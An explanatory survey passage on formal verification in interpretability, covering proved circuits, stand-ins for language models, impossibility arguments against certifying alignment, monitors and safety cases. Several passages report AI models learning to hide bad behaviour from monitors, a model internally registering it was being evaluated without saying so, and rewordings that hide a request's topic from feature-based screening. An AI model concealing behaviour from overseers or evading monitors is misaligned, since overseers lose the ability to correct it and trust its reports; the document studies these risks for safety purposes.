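*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, from February 2026, leaves both the search and the proof to software. The method joins a network and a candidate circuit into one larger network, so that an ordinary verifier can bound the difference between their outputs. It offers three kinds of guarantee:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's for every input in a region, with the removed components fixed at 0.
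- Patching robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance on listed inputs when the removed components take any values that inputs in a region can give them.
- Minimality means that removing further components would break the required guarantee. It comes in several strengths, from one component that the circuit can't lose to proof that no smaller circuit works.

In the main experiments, each region consisted of three images and all slight variations of them. The search removed one component at a time, but only if the verifier could prove that the circuit still met the guarantee. The researchers compared this with a search that checked only the three images. The components were single units in the digit classifier and filters in the other networks. (A filter is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image.)

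| Images | Largest change per pixel | Average circuit size, tested / proved | Tested circuits that hold on the whole region | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals | 0.015 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 0.005 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

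The search without proofs took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. Adding a few components fixed this. Proving patching robustness took longer, up to 90 minutes per circuit.

The proofs guarantee only a limited match between the circuit and the network. For the classifiers, they limit only the difference in the correct class's score, to 2 points for digits and 5 for traffic signs, so the circuit and the network might still choose different labels. The proofs also hold only for tiny regions of inputs. When the researchers let each pixel of a digit change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proved circuit grew from 16 units to 29, which is nearly the whole network. An explanation that must hold for more inputs may therefore simplify the network very little.

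As the earlier example with five hidden units showed, if adding a unit to a working circuit can break it, removing units one at a time can stop at a circuit that still contains a smaller working one. The paper proves that adding a component can't break a working circuit if the verifier checks input and patching robustness together, under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of component values from different inputs in the patching region must count as possible. A circuit that passes the check works for every value its missing components might take, and restoring a component gives it its true value, which is one of those values. One-at-a-time removal therefore ends with a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit. The condition about mixtures is demanding, though. Two units that always have equal values violate it, because a mixture could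 give them different values.

A different circuit might still be smaller. To test this, the researchers looked for small groups of components where every working circuit must include at least one member of each group. These groups give a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs on the digit classifier, the circuit found by removing components one at a time matched this limit.

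The four networks had between 8 and 72 components, whereas the perceptrons in GPT-2 small contain 36,864 units. The verifier had up to 45 seconds per query to split cases. At 45 seconds per unit, checking each of those units once would take 19 days, even if the verifier could answer every query in that time. Timeouts also weaken minimality, because a component has to stay in the circuit if the verifier can't show that removing it is safe.

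### Stand-ins for parts of a language model

Many explanations of language models describe a simpler network that stands in for part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study two common types. Both read a list of numbers h from the residual stream, the running total at each token to which every layer adds its results. Both compute

W′ φ(W h + b) + b′,

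where W and W′ are tables of weights, b and b′ are lists of constants, and φ is ReLU or a similar function. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce h itself. A transcoder learns to reproduce what the layer's perceptron would output. The values of φ(W h + b) are called features, and training keeps most of them at 0 for any given input. For GPT-2, h has 768 numbers and the stand-in has 24,576 features. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

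If the labels describe what a model is computing, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should keep most of the same features active. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five families of models by changing the text before a target word in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the model's internal values at the target word for the reworded versions and drew a box around those values. They then searched the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most.

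The table gives the overlap between the original top 20 and the top 20 at that point, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so 0.5 means about 13 shared features and 0.13 means between four and five.

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
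| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

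One example was a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. The permitted replacements included changing "someone" to "somebody". The search found a point in the resulting box where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight, so a person screening requests by reading these features might have missed the topic.

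Most points in a box don't correspond to any actual sentence, so the overlap for real rewordings may well be higher than in these results. A change in features also doesn't prove that the stand-in is wrong, since the model itself may respond differently. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

### How far can a stand-in stray from the model?

Stable features help explain a model only if the stand-in matches it. An autoencoder whose features never changed would pass any stability test but explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure faithfulness, using the largest error δ in any of the stand-in's outputs at any point in the box. A search for points with large errors gives a lower bound on δ, and a verifier proves an upper bound.

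This is feasible because a stand-in has only one non-linear layer, between two linear ones. The verifier can compute each feature's exact range over the box, then combine the rest of the calculation into a 768-by-768 table, so it never handles all 24,576 features together. On a laptop with a graphics card, checking one sentence at one layer took a median of 1.4 minutes.

The verifier proved that the GPT-2 autoencoder's errors at layer 1 were below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the residual stream. Errors were much larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders. The lower limits rose too, so loose bounds can't explain the increase with depth. Ladner and Althoff consider the later stand-ins too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. They found the same trend with depth in the other models. The autoencoder at the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B was relatively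 accurate, with median lower and upper error limits of 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced with a synonym.

They then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, adding a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. This reduced the proved upper limit by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder was also sparser, averaging 14 active features per input instead of 74, but it reproduced unaltered sentences slightly less well.

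The reduction is large, but the starting point was so poor that the median upper limit was still about 50 after retraining, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. In a separate test with boxes of equal size, retraining lowered the limit only for the larger boxes. For the smallest, it raised the median from 11 to 30.

Retraining hardly helped with the features themselves. Only two or three of the original top 20 provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. To prove that a feature stays, the verifier takes the feature's lowest possible value and checks that fewer than 20 other features could reach it. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the fragility of GPT-2. Another possible reason is that the count lets all the other features reach their highest values at the same time, though there may be no single point in the box where they do. The result therefore doesn't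 show that the other 17 or 18 features can all drop out.

Each proof covers one layer and starts from a box drawn around recorded values. A rewording that was not recorded could produce values outside the box. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a whole model by proving that everything one layer can output fits inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they used were about five times too small for this. Larger boxes make verification harder and may require larger boxes in later layers too. Even a proof for every layer would not show that the features include everything important the model represents.

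### Conditions that guarantee a decision

For small classifiers, software can derive an explanation directly from a proof. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique from logic called Craig interpolation. If a network predicts a high risk of heart attack for a patient, the statements "the input is this patient" and "the network does not predict a high risk of heart attack" contradict each other. The software uses a proof of this contradiction to extract a condition on the inputs that is true of the patient and guarantees the same prediction for everyone else who meets it. Unlike a list of fixed features, the condition can relate one feature to another, such as age to cholesterol level.

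For a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, this took 0.04 seconds per patient, but the conditions contained 51 inequalities on average. Simplifying them as far as possible took 17 seconds and left about four inequalities. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, a condition took about 10 seconds to compute and had 209 inequalities. Attempts to simplify these conditions ran out of time, so a proved explanation can be too long to be useful.

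### Models built from separate parts

A neural additive model adds the outputs of small networks, one for each feature. This structure makes short explanations easier to prove, but finding a network's exact minimum can be hard. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) therefore find each minimum only precisely enough to rank the features.

Suppose a loan applicant's score is 3 and any score of at least 0 means approval. A verifier bounds the maximum drop in score that changing each feature could cause. It proves that this maximum is between 4.0 and 4.5 for income, between 1.2 and 1.5 for debt, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for age. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranking is certain. If income stays fixed, the other two can lower the score by at most 2.3, which guarantees approval. Fixing debt and age without income doesn't guarantee it, so income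 alone is the smallest sufficient reason. With more features, the algorithm uses the ranking to search for how many it must fix, and about five checks of the full model are enough for 30 features.

On breast cancer data, the method found explanations with an average of 4 features in 36 seconds. Dropping features one at a time took more than ten minutes and left about 16. On one set of credit data, the new method was slower, but its explanations were smaller, with 5.6 features instead of at least 9.5. The guarantees are narrower than those for the strict sufficient reasons discussed earlier, because they hold only when the free features stay within a small distance of their actual values.

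People often interpret additive models by plotting each feature's contribution at many points. To test this, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling was much faster, but on two credit datasets, the verifier confirmed only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations. Narrow dips between the sampled points can reverse a decision.

Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a level of debt that matters only when income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard when each part of the model may depend on a small, fixed number of features. They also describe two ways around this hardness.

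One is to require a stronger kind of sufficient reason, in which each part of the model may choose its own value for a feature that several parts share. In their example, x1 and x3 are fixed at 1 and x2 is free. One part gives −2 if x2 = 0 and 3 if x2 = 1, and the other gives 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so fixing x1 and x3 is sufficient to keep it positive. But if the first part uses x2 = 0 and the second uses x2 = 1, the total is −4, so x1 and x3 don't meet the stronger requirement. Ignoring that the parts share a feature loses information, as it did for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), but it lets the software analyse each part separately. The resulting explanations are always valid, though sometimes larger than necessary.

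The other way is to let features interact only within small groups. Each group then acts like a single part of an additive model, and the method finds the smallest ordinary sufficient reason. On nine data sets, it produced smaller explanations on average than two versions of one-at-a-time removal, and it was the fastest on seven. For one credit data set, its explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with at least 55% for the other two methods. Larger groups can make a model more accurate, but they make explanations harder to compute. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed interactions among four features in a model of bicycle rentals, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the method no longer solved every case.

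### Programs in place of transformers

All these proofs concern a fixed number of inputs. For texts of unlimited length, the corresponding questions about transformers are undecidable in general, but Jiang and colleagues used an existing tool to prove some claims about C-RASP programs. Their translation turns each count in a program into a running total that changes as the program reads a text, so a proof by induction can cover every length. For example, suppose one program counts a's and b's separately and accepts a text if there are more a's, while another tracks only the difference and accepts if it is positive. Before the first token, the second program's total equals the first program's count of a's minus its count of b's. Each new token preserves this equality, so the programs agree on all texts.

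Jiang and colleagues also generate programs from examples. Their software starts with an arbitrary program and makes small random changes, such as replacing "and" with "or". It usually keeps changes that reduce errors or simplify the program, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Given 1,000 examples of up to 100 tokens, the software produced accurate programs for most of the 18 test languages. But accuracy on examples doesn't prove that a program is correct. For one language, the program was right on 98% of unseen texts, yet the software found no provably correct program within 300 seconds, even when it had a correct, more complicated program to compare against.

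In another test, the software had to find a program that fitted all the examples and provably accepted only texts allowed by a separate rule. The search again added the verifier's counterexamples to its examples and succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

Such a program can do the task itself, so there is no transformer to explain and no stand-in that might differ from it. But the test languages are simple patterns of symbols, and C-RASP can't express some equally simple ones, such as the set of texts with an even number of a's. For languages like this, the best programs classified fewer than 80% of the training examples correctly.

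## Do these limits rule out safety claims based on interpretability?

The limits rule out a procedure that gives a correct and prompt verdict on every possible network, but not a well-supported claim about one network on a stated set of inputs. Several papers argue from the theorems that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe, or explain it both accurately and understandably. The theorems alone don't establish this, and the extra steps in the argument are open to dispute.

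### The argument from impossibility

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast (polynomial-time) when certifying alignment over an open-ended range of inputs. The table shows the steps from the underlying theorems to the conclusion that certification is impossible.

| Step | Status |
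|---|---|
| A safety claim covers everything a system might do on any input. | Interpretation. Many safety claims are narrower. |
| No algorithm decides all such claims for systems that can run any program. | Theorem (Rice's) |
| No fast algorithm decides all such claims for feedforward ReLU networks. | Theorem, if P ≠ NP |
| Running a system on some inputs can't settle what it does on the rest. | Theorem, for checkers that only run the system |
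| Nobody can establish that a particular system is safe. | Interpretation. It doesn't follow from the theorems. |

Agarwal limits the undecidability result to idealised systems. Deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the relevant result for them is NP-hardness. Agarwal claims NP-hardness for every non-trivial alignment property, which is too strong, because running the model once settles a claim about a single input. The hardness applies to properties such as never outputting 1, whatever the input.

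*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends a similar argument to finite hardware by considering all finite machines, however large. But a company running a system on particular computers needs an answer only for those computers, and the question is decidable for a fixed amount of memory.

### Running a network and reading its weights

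Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, every classifier with θ below 0.1 outputs 1 on every test. A sound tester would have to reject them all, including the aligned ones.

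But anyone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05, which is a sound, complete and fast check. Agarwal defines a checker as receiving the whole system, including the parameters, yet the proof assumes that the checker has only the outputs on the inputs it tries. The theorem therefore limits testing based on inputs and outputs, while interpretability researchers also examine a network's internals. Real networks rarely store the relevant fact in a single number, so a check that reads the weights may still require a very hard calculation.

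Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLUs to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A range checker proved this for smaller boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but its results were inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but it shows only that the checker's ranges are loose, not that every fast checker would fail. Each ReLU bends along one line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output must occur at a corner of one of them, and checking every corner would settle the claim exactly.

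### Must an accurate explanation be too long to understand?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that decides mortgage applications from 100 features. A list of every feature and weight would be accurate but useless to the applicant, while an explanation based on the top two features would leave out the other 98 that contributed.

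The supporting theorem is the standard counting result that no lossless compression method shortens every string. Yampolskiy applies it by treating an explanation as a lossless encoding of the model and its data. That step is an interpretation, and it sets a stricter standard than most explanations are meant to meet, since an explanation of one decision need not contain enough information to reconstruct the model.

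Suppose a bank computes the score 60x1 + 60x2 + x3 + … + x100, where each feature is 0 or 1, and approves any application that scores at least 100. If x1 and x2 are both 1, the score is at least 120, so the explanation "x1 and x2 were enough" is short and true for every combination of the other 98 features, even though those features also contribute to the score. Some networks have no explanations this short, but the compression theorem doesn't show which ones.

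Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms, so by this comparison some decisions would have no explanation. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the comparison may not preserve what a decision means. It also conflates explaining why a decision is correct with explaining how the system reached it. A chess program's queen sacrifice may be correct for reasons that are very hard to prove, but the record of the program's calculation always proves that it chose that move. Claims about what a system does on a given input can be proved in the same way.

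The record may still be too long for anyone to read. Its length matters when a person must understand the explanation, but software can check proofs that are too long for people to read.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

The main objection to the argument from impossibility is that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. Chip designers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables, yet the same kind of solver has failed on random formulas with fewer than a thousand, so a problem's structure can matter more than its size. The hardness proofs use networks constructed from formulas, tiles and graphs. Training produces networks by a completely different process, and nobody has proved that it tends to produce hard cases.

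When a sound verifier proves a claim, as verifiers have done for small image classifiers, the claim is true however hard the general problem is. The theorems imply only that a sound verifier will sometimes be slow or return "unknown". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about alignment in general but agrees that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

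Some recent evidence suggests that trained language models are more orderly than researchers feared. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, a unit's positive or negative side) have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important update but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also found only a 2.9% increase in a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, after removing the weakest 92% of unit activations.

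These findings make it more plausible that people can describe what most units do. They are weaker evidence about safety claims, because an average loss barely reflects rare inputs. The removed activations might matter only on the few prompts that a safety case is about.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that computational hardness would explain why circuits often fail on new inputs, though limited test data can cause the same failures. Other setbacks also have more than one possible cause. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024–2025, different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results. That could happen even with unlimited computing power, if several maps fit the evidence equally well.

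A second reply is that networks may not stay typical once people start checking them. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that cryptography gives a general reason to expect that someone could deliberately produce networks that are hard to check. Such arguments depend on certain problems being hard to solve, and in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, though not in the US government's standards for resisting quantum computers.

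Developers can unintentionally train a model to evade a monitor. If they keep adjusting the model until the monitor stops flagging bad behaviour, they may remove the behaviour or only hide it from the monitor. Großmann cites research in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning encouraged concealment. A checker's record on ordinary networks is therefore poor evidence of how well it works on networks trained against it.

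The worst-case objection succeeds against the claim that trained networks are impossible to check, but it doesn't show that checking them is easy. The objection is weakest where someone has an incentive to defeat the checker.

### What would change if P equals NP?

Whether P equals NP was unresolved as of 3 December 2026. A proof that they differ would make many of the hardness results unconditional, but it wouldn't show that any trained network is hard to check. A proof that they are equal would remove only some of the limits.

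| Problem | Unproven assumption behind its intractability | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an idealised transformer accepts any text | None | Still undecidable |
| The same for transformers with one-position attention | None | Decidable, but still not in polynomial time |
| Checking a sufficient reason, or finding the smallest reason or circuit | P ≠ NP | Polynomial time |
| Computing exact Shapley values | Follows from P ≠ NP | Could still be intractable, but approximate counting would take polynomial time |
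| Choosing between explanations that pass every available test | None, because computing power isn't the obstacle | Unchanged |

The practical effect would depend on the algorithm. One that took n^100 steps would run in polynomial time, but would need 10^300 steps for a problem of size 1,000. A fast algorithm would make verification much easier, and would also break the cryptography that makes networks that are deliberately hard to verify plausible.

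Agarwal argues that the limit on testing would hold even if P equals NP, which is correct for a checker that only runs the network. But if P equals NP, a checker that reads the weights could determine in polynomial time whether a ReLU network's output ever falls below a threshold in a given region, without testing any inputs.

### Building systems that are easier to check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. Their informal proof adapts the diagonal argument for the halting problem to a model that contains a copy of the checker. On real hardware, this argument fails if the checker needs more time or memory than the model has.

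One proposal for avoiding the problem is to build systems only from components with a proven property, joined by operations that preserve it, so that nobody has to check the finished system. The main example is halting. Each layer of a network takes a fixed number of steps, so a finite stack of layers always halts. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might never stop, so the proposal adds a counter that forces it to.

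If a system always halts, its other properties are decidable only if its inputs are also bounded. Melo and colleagues argue that halting is enough, but the counting transformers described earlier always halt, and no algorithm can decide whether a given one accepts at least one text. Even a decidable property can be impractical to check. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable scale, but one processor doing a billion checks a second would need about 38 million years to do 2^80 of them.

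Melo and colleagues also suggest giving a system a reward that falls over time, so that stopping eventually becomes the better option. Unlike a counter, which stops any system, a falling reward stops only a system that pursues the reward. Whether a trained network does so is the kind of question they wanted to avoid.

The proposal also includes a filter, a program called a judge that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. The combined system can then never give an output that the judge rejects, whatever network it contains. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

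Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty moves to the judge. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work might seem harmless given current knowledge but be dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a similar interaction, so a judge may need facts that nobody has yet. Großmann also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, in some settings, no efficient filter can reliably identify harmful outputs.

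Choosing the components is hard for a similar reason. Two programs that always halt still always halt when one runs after the other, but many safety properties can be lost when components are combined. For example, two heating controllers might each stay within a safe limit of 10 kilowatts but together overload a circuit that can carry only 15. Someone has to prove that each way of joining components preserves the property. Melo and colleagues say that decidability is a starting point for alignment, not a solution to it. The approach is most useful for narrow properties that people can define exactly, such as a limit on running time or a list of permitted actions.

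### What interpretability teams now aim for

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, where researchers now judge methods by their performance on tasks connected to safety goals.

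Lindsey's reasons are practical. Models have taken part in unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to find out why. Models also increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so investigators may learn less from reading their outputs.

One of Anthropic's newer tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates a model's internal values into text. It uses one language model trained to describe a list of these values in words and another trained to reconstruct the values from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

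A description that allows a good reconstruction of the internal values must carry information about them, but it may be false when read as ordinary English. Because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Short explanations still lose information, as Yampolskiy expects, but this approach measures part of the loss instead of treating any loss as failure.

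According to Lindsey, monitors based on interpretability tools already run in production but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This claim is much weaker than a proof of safety, and none of the impossibility theorems contradicts it. A monitor can be useful if it catches some problems that other methods miss.

How much a monitor adds to an output filter depends on whether they miss the same cases. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1%. If the same unusual inputs defeat both, they still miss 10%.

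### What can a safety case demand?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state whether they have given up soundness, completeness or speed, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal points out that this figure describes results on an internal test set and doesn't bound the model's behavior outside it.

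A claim based on interpretability can meet this standard if it names the property, the set of inputs and the permitted error rate. For example, someone could refute the claim that "this monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of the requests in last month's traffic that meet a written definition of harmful", but "this monitor detects deception" is too vague.

By the earlier calculation, establishing even this claim takes about 3,000 harmful requests with no misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 in a random sample means examining about 30 million requests, and someone has to identify the harmful ones without relying on the monitor. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores accurate without labelled data from outside.

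The same paper shows why the set of inputs matters. One of its certificates concerns how sensitive embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) are to changes. The proof is sound for every input, but its conclusion depends on a premise about that input. Experiments supported using the certificate for long questions but not for short adversarial ones. Citing the proof in a safety case without checking the premise would overstate what has been shown.

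An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to how often a system will fail under attack, because attackers search for the inputs that cause errors. Even a low rate can still be too high. A system that fails on one request in a million will fail about 1,000 times a day if it handles a billion requests daily. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a safety case needs either a proof that covers the relevant inputs or safeguards that still work when the model fails.

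Evaluators should also define failure before they run the tests. Großmann warns that if people call any bad outcome misalignment after the fact, they can use the term to explain every failure but not to predict any. Similarly, courts in negligence cases judge an action by what people could have known at the time.

### What can a legal duty to explain demand?

A law can require that the reasons people receive be true in a specified sense. If a bank cites income and missed payments, the law could require this reason to hold for every past application with the same values, which the bank can check by running its model on its records. The law could instead require the reason to hold for every possible applicant, a much stronger guarantee that may need a verifier.

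A duty to give *the* reason for a decision makes less sense, because a decision can have many equally short sufficient reasons. Finding the shortest one could require an impractical search without helping the applicant. A law also can't guarantee a complete and readable explanation of every model, but Rao's theorem doesn't show that regulators must give up on accuracy.

Lawmakers can also regulate the choice of model. Some kinds of model are much easier to check than others, so a law could require lenders to use a kind whose stated reasons can be verified quickly. Or it could allow any model but place the burden of proof on the lender, so that a verifier's answer of "unknown" counts as a failure. A sound checker will then reject some safe models. Regulators have to decide whether that is acceptable, and the answer may differ between a film recommendation and a medical diagnosis.

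Enforcing such rules also requires giving auditors access to the weights, because tests from the outside have the weaknesses described earlier.
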